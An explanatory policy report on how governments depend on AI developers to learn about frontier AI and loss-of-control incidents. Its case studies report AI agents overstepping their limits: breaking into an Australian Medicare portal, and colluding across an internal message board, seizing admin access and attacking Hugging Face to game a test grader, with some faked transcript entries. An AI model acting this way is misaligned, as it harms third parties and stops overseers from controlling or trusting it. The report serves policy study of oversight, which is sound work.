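# How governments depend on AI companies to understand frontier AI

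## Frontier AI, loss of control, and the agencies that must judge them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, explaining a contract or looking for security holes in a network. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build frontier models and are known as developers. A developer produces a model through a training run, a computation that can occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months and that sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers.

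Governments want frontier AI models for defense and intelligence work, and they worry about the damage the models could do. To judge a model's usefulness or dangers, officials need people who understand it, computers large enough to run it, its weights, and records of what it did. The companies that sell the models have most of these, so governments learn about frontier AI largely through them.

The frontier moves with every release, so it is hard to define in rules. When President Trump asked developers in June 2026 to show the government their strongest models before release, he left the key term, "covered frontier model", undefined. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies had 60 days to define it, based on a classified test of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models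 qualify, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* by Horizon, which runs fellowships that place technical staff in federal offices. This definition depends on a model's hacking skill, so it is narrower than the general idea of frontier AI and does not address whether a model does what its operators want.

### What loss of control means

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Suppose a company sets an AI agent (a model plus software that lets it take actions on a computer) to fix a bug, and the agent starts copying files from a server unrelated to the task. If an engineer notices and shuts it down within a minute, the agent has acted against its operator's intentions, but the operator has kept control.

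The closest official wording dates from October 16, 2026, and covers mainly the first half. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or the measures that keep humans in oversight. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump ordered agencies in late September to use in place of "artificial intelligence". TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* points out that his order kept the existing legal definition of AI. So the agencies are writing about today's systems, not the hypothetical AI far beyond human ability that researchers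 call "superintelligence".

The word "uninstructed" separates a control incident from misuse, so an agent that breaks into a bank on its operator's orders is a case of misuse. The agencies also exclude actions that an adversary directs. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the examples of a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that the model reads, and a backdoor that someone planted in the model on purpose. The article also distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cyber incidents, in which the computer system is the target. One event can be both, since a rogue agent may break into a third party's network. Other control incidents involve no hacking, such as when an agent moves physical machinery without permission, contacts outsiders or makes unauthorized payments.

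This distinction is clear in principle but hard for outsiders to apply. To classify an event, an investigator needs the operator's records of what instructions the agent received, who gave them, and what the agent read while working.

Ordinary software also departs from what its owner intended when it crashes or gets a sum wrong, but a conventional bug usually stays in place until someone repairs it. An agent pursues a goal and can look for a way around whatever blocks it, so the three agencies advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit gaps in their controls. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that some participants at a NIST workshop of more than 400 people warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. NIST concluded that response procedures written for conventional software may be incomplete for AI.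 Its own categories are still loose, though, since it is considering a single volume of guidance for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

### Why outsiders see so little of it

An outsider with access to a model can test many of its abilities directly. For example, a tester can give it a program with a known flaw, ask it to find the flaw, and score the result. But whether an agent will escape its limits depends on the conditions in which it works, such as how long the task runs, how many tools it has, and how closely anyone watches. The riskiest conditions often arise before a model's public release, during training, the developer's own tests, and internal use by its staff. The US cyber-defense agency CISA says the October guidance is aimed particularly at "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary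 SI incident practices*.

For such incidents, the agencies recommend that the developer first set the boundary of the agent's task. It then needs a way to notice when the agent crosses that boundary, such as a canary, a decoy placed where no agent should be. After an alarm, the developer should stop the agent, preserve the weights and the environment in which the agent was running, and read the logs to work out what happened. All of these steps take place on the developer's own systems. If the developer set the boundary carelessly or kept poor logs, a government may have nothing to examine later.

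Reporting begins only after that. Developers must still obey any cyber-incident laws that apply to them, but the agencies ask them to share details of control incidents and near-misses voluntarily, as The Vanguard USA reports. Some of these incidents are unlike typical cyber incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first case before the new White House task force concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

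Where no law requires developers to report incidents, outsiders depend on developers to tell them, including the owners of systems that an agent has broken into. In an opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) complains that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Voluntary disclosure also makes the size of the problem hard to estimate, because a list of the incidents developers chose to reveal cannot show how many others went unreported or unnoticed.

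Developers' own knowledge of frontier AI is also incomplete. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and that the company makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals work to comparable standards. The paper argues for shared industry standards, which OpenAI would help to shape, but admitting the monitoring problem has no obvious commercial benefit for the company. If OpenAI is right, a government with full access to one developer's logs would have only a partial view of that developer's models and almost no view of other developers' models.

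### The official bodies

In the United States, this work falls to several agencies that mainly do other things. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, and its director also commands the military's cyber forces. The NSA's AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, works with companies on securing their models and co-wrote the October guidance. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies and, under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, sets priorities for collecting information on foreign AI. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, heads the Pentagon's technology office and is also the department's chief technology officer. The offices under him include DARPA, which funds high-risk military research.

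The unit most directly responsible for testing is a small civilian office in NIST, part of the Commerce Department. It was first called the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, since autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In its official description of the office's work, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, NIST calls CAISSI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and asks it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits loss of control. "Such as" leaves room for it, and CAISSI co-wrote the guidance on control incidents, but a unit with few staff will tend to start with the listed risks. NIST also expects the center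 to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, so the same office tests the industry's products and defends its interests overseas.

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories have large supercomputers and a scientific workforce. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain nuclear weapons and have the secure facilities that classified testing requires. According to Horizon, the department's laboratories were the first places to host frontier models in classified settings.

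The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's main office for frontier AI and tests models from the American developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that neither UK AISI nor its American counterpart has direct regulatory powers. By contrast, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under a binding law, the AI Act.

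### Who has held the task in Washington

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. His administration created the AI Safety Institute the same year, and Anthropic and OpenAI later agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. His administration renamed the institute CAISI later that year, but its testing work continued. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the name change as a deliberate turn away from "safety".

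Official interest rose again in the spring of 2026 because of Anthropic's Mythos model. The company withheld it from the public because it was skilled at finding security flaws. In early May, an AFP report in Expansión, *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026), named Mythos as the apparent reason an administration that had opposed intervention now wanted to evaluate new models before release. By then, American media were reporting that the NSA had obtained Mythos and was testing it.

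Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, setting up a voluntary review of new models focused on cyber risk. The order gave the NSA a central role and NIST only a consulting one. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, which includes the effort to make models act on human values, toward AI security, which includes protecting AI systems from attack. Loss of control fits awkwardly under AI security because the danger comes from the system that officials are trying to protect. In October, loss of control returned to official documents as a matter of incident response.

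By then the main decisions were being made in the White House. Late in September Trump and the heads of several technology companies agreed to a voluntary accord on internal model evaluations, outside audits and oversight by company boards. On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press account in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. According to the biographies in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, all four have legal training. Clayton also has an engineering degree and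 once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, Michael was an Uber executive, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The biographies show no background in AI research for any of the four, so the Force will rely on other people for technical judgment.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15, which began a 120-day term ending on February 12, 2027, though TechRadar notes that the charter allows an extension. By then the Force must give Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get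 around their models' safeguards, which matters a good deal for what officials can know.

For now, the Force relies on persuasion. Michael will build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of such events, and Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will lead a working group on the accord. The four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, Stan reports. Clayton has said he expects governance to grow out of dialogue and has pointed to risk management at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the effort lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

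At the same meeting, the Force agreed to commission a risk report from the President's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. This is the closest the Force has come to addressing loss of control directly. The advisers are presumably the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, co-chaired by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Horizon lists Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Kupor's old firm, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, among the council's members.

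Other parts of the government have reorganized around the Force. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own task force, which serves as the department's contact point with Clayton's group. The department wants to counter misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters, according to the account of the task force's founding memorandum in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. These dangers all involve human culprits, whom prosecutors know how to pursue.

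In three years the lead role has passed from a civilian testing institute to a group of senior officials around the President, but the developers still hold the evidence. Does this dependence lead officials to rate the risk of loss of control higher or lower than they would if they could see the logs? And does a government's view of the danger change when it builds its own means of studying frontier models?

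## What it means for a government to depend on developers for knowledge

Governments rely on contractors for many things they could not build themselves, and they can ordinarily inspect what they buy. An army that buys trucks can drive them, weigh them, take an engine apart and reject the batch if it falls short of the contract. The manufacturer knows more about trucks than the army does, but the army has the trucks and can hire any competent mechanic to examine them.

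Technical dependence goes further. An agency is technically dependent when it cannot learn, check or interpret important facts about a system without the developer's help. Three tests show how deep the dependence is:

- Discovery: can the agency find out that a fact exists without the developer telling it?
- Checking: can the agency check what the developer says?
- Questioning: can the agency put its own question to the system, for example by running the model under conditions that officials have chosen?

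An agency can depend on a company for some kinds of knowledge and not others. Officials who buy access to a released model can test it as much as they like, and may learn a good deal about its skill at hacking or chemistry. But that access would not reveal that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment last month.

The dependence may also grow. Voluntary information-sharing is likely to become less reliable as companies have more to lose from transparency, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

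### What a developer sees and an agency does not

An agency cannot observe a model during the riskiest stages, which are training, testing before release and internal use. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to sell drove the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent that broke into an Australian government website was also internal.

Developers also keep the logs of their models' training and evaluation runs. OpenAI found the Australian break-in by searching records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and no government has those records.

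Failed and discarded tests are even harder to see. A developer can run an evaluation, find a fault in it, and repeat or drop it, and outsiders may never hear about the first attempt. The fault itself can matter. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. An official who saw only the final score would not have known that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones with impossible tasks.

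### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website where researchers look up aggregate statistics. The website belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance program Medicare. The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the timeline.

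Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public files. (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as June 18, which it still was in the United States.) OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12.

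The company told the Australian government about the flaw on September 10, in an email to an inbox where the public reports security flaws. Staff at Services Australia saw the email the next afternoon. They began checking the claim after the weekend, and on September 15 they confirmed the flaw and alerted the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

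Australia's government did not detect the intrusion itself, and OpenAI was only partly to blame for that. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the intruder was on a government server and that Albanese said the inquiry would ask why government systems had missed it. Better monitoring of the portal might have alerted officials to the break-in in June, but they would probably still have needed OpenAI's records to link it to an OpenAI agent.

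The news reached the Prime Minister's office 92 days after the break-in. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 54 of those days, then knew about it for at least 29 before telling Canberra. Its email then took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office from elsewhere in the Australian government. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's copy of a news story, reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived. If that is right, OpenAI already knew about the breach when the two men met, although Altman may not have.

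Australia did better at checking OpenAI's claims. Services Australia confirmed the flaw within five days of the email, and the Australian Signals Directorate, an electronic intelligence and cyber agency, helped with a forensic investigation. OpenAI had mentioned activity on several government websites. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Marles said that the agent's visits to three others appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. Officials could test claims like these against evidence on Australian servers. They could not similarly check whether OpenAI's search of its own logs had found every Australian site, or what instructions the agent had been given.

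The questioning test went worst. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence, so officials could question the company's staff, but to question the system they would have had to give the same agent a similar task and watch whether it broke in again. The public version of ChatGPT would be a poor substitute, because the agent lacked the safeguards that public models have. In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Parliament therefore also depended on the company for an account of the repairs.

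### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face itself detected the break-in to its systems. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked them and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed its data.

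OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the company traced the intrusion to its own agents. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. The next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI told the public on July 21. Hugging Face had discovered the attack and OpenAI had identified the attacker, so governments depended on companies for both facts.

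Outsiders could not see much of what happened before the attack on Hugging Face. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages inside OpenAI's network, and around May 26 an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that it did not need to stop. On July 5, after the store had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, and cyber tests resumed on July 7, four days before the attack began.

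Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that the managers responsible for incidents had not understood the importance of the agents' message board. Even a developer that fully intended to share what it knew could not have warned a government about a danger its managers had not recognized.

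### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI then invited three outsiders to study the agents' behavior: two from METR, a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the study as well as its findings.

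The investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. OpenAI also chose the period under review, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the notes in May and the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's own network. The agreement did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

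The investigators still learned a lot. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many were trying to fool the program that scored their test, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack fell outside their task, but took part anyway. About 7 percent of the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent did, contained faked entries that showed one command while the machine ran another. All the faking that the investigators spotted was small-scale testing, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

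Their work also shows how far an outsider can check a developer. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a much broader set, and the investigators substantially expanded and revised their report. To test whether the new set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. This check worked because they could compare two records of the same events.

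Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. Even a government with complete logs would have the same problem unless it had trustworthy tools of its own.

The investigators could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. Shutting the model down was sensible, but it left the investigators with only records of past behavior. The agreed questions also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR had argued that a fuller inquiry should examine this,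 trace the behavior to particular training runs and assess the developer's fixes. It thought such work could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI's openness. They also admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms too restrictive for a truly independent inquiry, and wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary. That is one person's opinion, but the developer did decide what the investigators could examine, and this is the arrangement's weak point.

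### Notification and its limits

Officials in the United States and Australia have mostly responded by demanding earlier notice. Stan reports that the Super Intelligence Force warned in October against late notice, and also against "inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Emil Michael's planned reporting system could bring news faster if companies use it.

Australia plans to legally require AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behavior, meaning conduct the developer did not intend. In November, Prime Minister Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including this one. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The review also asked for clear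 deadlines and proposed making it a criminal offense for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

A reporting deadline would have addressed the 29 days or more in which OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach and had not reported it, but not the weeks before the company noticed. A duty to report also does not help an agency check what it receives. Australia's proposed regulator could go further, because it would evaluate models independently and oversee security both during development and after release. How much it learns will depend on whether it can test unreleased models.

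Outside testing can reveal behavior that no company has reported, as UK AISI's cyber tests did. Egan and colleagues suggest stronger legal protection for whistleblowers, which would help facts reach the government without management's approval. They also want officials to plan for compulsory information-sharing and testing in case voluntary measures prove inadequate.

### The case that this is ordinary reliance

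OpenAI came forward in both cases. It publicly identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack the day after it found the link, then published an account of the warnings it had missed and gave outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. It found the Medicare breach by searching its own records and reported it, though late and to a poor address. Marles called the impact "relatively minor". A secretive company might have said nothing, and Australia might never have known about the breach.

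OpenAI's candor is a good reason to treat its disclosures as valuable evidence, but it does not make the Australian government any less dependent on developers. Although candor makes dependence less harmful, an agency that cannot check a developer's claims cannot tell whether the developer is being candid or evasive.

The other objection is that governments rely on private firms in many technical fields and generally cope. In some of those fields, however, governments built up their own knowledge. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, and the early internet came out of DARPA research. Private companies have dominated AI since the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's models. Egan and colleagues also report that companies own almost 94 percent of the AI computing capacity in the United States. An agency that wants its own frontier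 AI specialists therefore has to get both the people and the computing capacity largely from the industry it is trying to understand.

The objection is right that governments can improve their own defenses without any developer's permission. Hugging Face, a private company with its own logs and security staff, detected its intruder within days, while the Australian government missed one on its portal for 83 days, until OpenAI wrote to it. But better defenses reveal only the incidents that reach systems outside the developer's own, and the notes that OpenAI's agents exchanged in May were on OpenAI's servers.

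## Briefings, voluntary testing and contractor studies

The Medicare break-in came to light because OpenAI reviewed its own records. More routinely, officials learn about frontier models from briefings, tests that developers agree to, and studies that agencies commission. How much an agency learns depends on who chooses the questions, which evidence reaches it, and who may publish the results.

### Briefings

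In a briefing, a company's staff describe a model and officials ask questions. Briefings cost little and can happen within days, which matters when a release is close. The company chooses when to hold the briefing, what to cover and which results to show.

Anthropic's April 2026 briefings on Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public, had a large effect. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware). *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. CIO Dive reports that national security officials were pressing policymakers over the risks by early May. Trump signed Executive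 Order 14409 on June 2.

Anthropic's evidence was better than most briefings can offer because outsiders could check the central claim: a software maker that learns of a flaw can reproduce it. Outsiders cannot check a claim about how a model behaved during training in this way, so officials can learn about hacking skill from a briefing more reliably than about loss of control. This may help explain why the government's next step dealt only with hacking, although the danger from hacking was pressing enough to explain that choice on its own. The NSA was reportedly testing the model itself by early May, so officials did not have to rely on the briefings for long.

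OpenAI also briefed the government on its plans and GPT-5.6's capabilities before launching the model on June 26. In response, officials asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners. OpenAI did so and told them who the partners were. The administration had cleared a broad launch by July 8, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. The public learned of the briefing and the request from OpenAI's announcement and a post by Altman, who called the limit "bad news".

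Sometimes the information comes from a company other than the developer. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* reports that the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access. Anthropic's public users lost the models too. Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, apparently triggered the restrictions, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The article criticizes the lack of a formal test or agreed threshold behind the decision. If that is right, one company's private report had more effect than a testing program that Anthropic had joined nearly two years earlier.

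Executives also brief legislators in closed session. The secrecy lets a company describe a flaw it hasn't fixed without helping attackers. But no independent researcher is in the room to dispute what the company says, and legislators who want to quote it later may need the company's consent.

### Testing by agreement

Testing lets officials investigate their own questions about a model. The American program began in August 2024, when the AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

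On May 5, 2026, the institute, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson calls them "updated MOUs". A memorandum of understanding (MOU) sets out what two parties intend to do and is usually not legally binding.

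A test begins when a developer offers a model, which may be unreleased. Developers frequently supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards. This helps testers measure the model's skill, since a public model may refuse a request to write an attack program. Officials may also learn more about loss of control from the altered version, since the agent in the Medicare break-in lacked those safeguards too.

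CAISI's staff then run their tests. Experts from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, so a weapons specialist can ask the model questions that would themselves reveal secrets. The developer learns of the results and decides what to change, because the agreements are meant only to lead to "voluntary product improvements".

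By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had not yet released. The total also includes tests done after release, and NIST's announcement does not list the models, so readers cannot tell how many tests came early enough to affect a launch.

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI chooses its tests, which mainly cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The developer chooses which model to offer and when. CAISI can therefore test the models it receives and check some of what a developer says about them, but it cannot discover a model that no developer offers.

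*Tom's Hardware* reported in May that all five major developers were participating, but its list left out Meta. In June the administration was pressing Meta, which had launched its Muse Spark model in April, to accept the same reviews. Meta told Reuters that it hoped to sign soon. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early August Meta became the third major developer to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing.

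Congress and the public have less information than CAISI's staff. The office has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reports that members of Congress began asking in August why the office's reports on the safety of particular AI systems had suddenly stopped. It also quotes two former officials as saying that the White House had recently asked the office's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that officials could now alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that a closer tie to Trump could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. The agreements give outsiders no right to see the results, so officials decide whether to publish them.

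### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Section 3 of the June order, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process in four steps:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, to measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides where to set the threshold and which models cross it. A model above it becomes a "covered frontier model".
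3. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum and come before the release to trusted partners, so the government may see a model well before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and an early unsigned version would have made the review mandatory, *Tom's Hardware* reports. In the signed order, Trump ruled out using the section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that he could not lawfully have imposed one without authority from a statute.

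The benchmark measures only hacking skill, which is relevant to loss of control because an agent that cannot defeat ordinary defenses is easier to contain. But a high score shows that a model could break out of a network, not whether it would do so without instructions. A model that deceived its supervisors but was a mediocre hacker could fall below the threshold, and the government would have no claim under the order to see it early.

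The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that, because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and the public cannot comment on the standard as it can on most federal rules. The firm also expects foreign developers to hesitate before handing models to an American intelligence agency. There is a good case for some secrecy, because a published hacking benchmark would show attackers what the government can detect and let developers train their models specifically for the test. But officials could keep the exact tasks secret and still disclose how they set the threshold and how often models cross it.

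The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. An agency with its own benchmark can form its own view of a model instead of depending on the developer's, but Congress and the public then have to trust the agency.

Whether the order is voluntary is also open to dispute. The Center for American Progress argues that, after the action against Anthropic and the limits on GPT-5.6, no developer can safely refuse, and it calls the result a licensing system in all but name. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. This pressure is real, but it mainly affects who can use a model and when. Section 3 still gives the government no right to a developer's training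 logs or to models the developer keeps for itself.

### The finished framework and its participants

Executive Order 14409 also told agencies to turn the access arrangements into a detailed voluntary framework. They finished by the August 1 deadline, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The article also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Yet those three companies and Meta had not seen the details before an industry meeting on August 4, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Both accounts could be true if the companies saw an early draft but not the final version.

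OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the framework at the White House that day, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff also took part. Companies that were not invited could not learn the terms. It was also unclear whether allied governments could become trusted partners, so a country such as the United Kingdom could not tell whether the process would help it see American models earlier.

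Outsiders know the framework's contents only from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They say it covers closed-source models, whose developers do not publish the weights, and excludes open ones. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either criterion. During the review, the model would sit in a high-security environment that only some employees could access, with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

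The most important detail for loss of control is when companies share their models. At the August 4 meeting, officials reportedly encouraged them to share models as close as possible to public release, not at an early stage. Testers then examine something close to the product, and developers risk less if a secret leaks. But an evaluation at that point comes after the training and much of the internal use in which the summer's incidents began. An internal research model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack would have no release date from which to count back 30 days.

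In early August, the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists who has access to it among the unknowns. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.) Public information therefore does not show which companies joined. Attending the August meeting does not establish that a company joined, and neither does having a CAISI agreement. Those agreements are separate from the June order, although CNA reports that CAISI's successor, CAISSI, plays a part in the framework.

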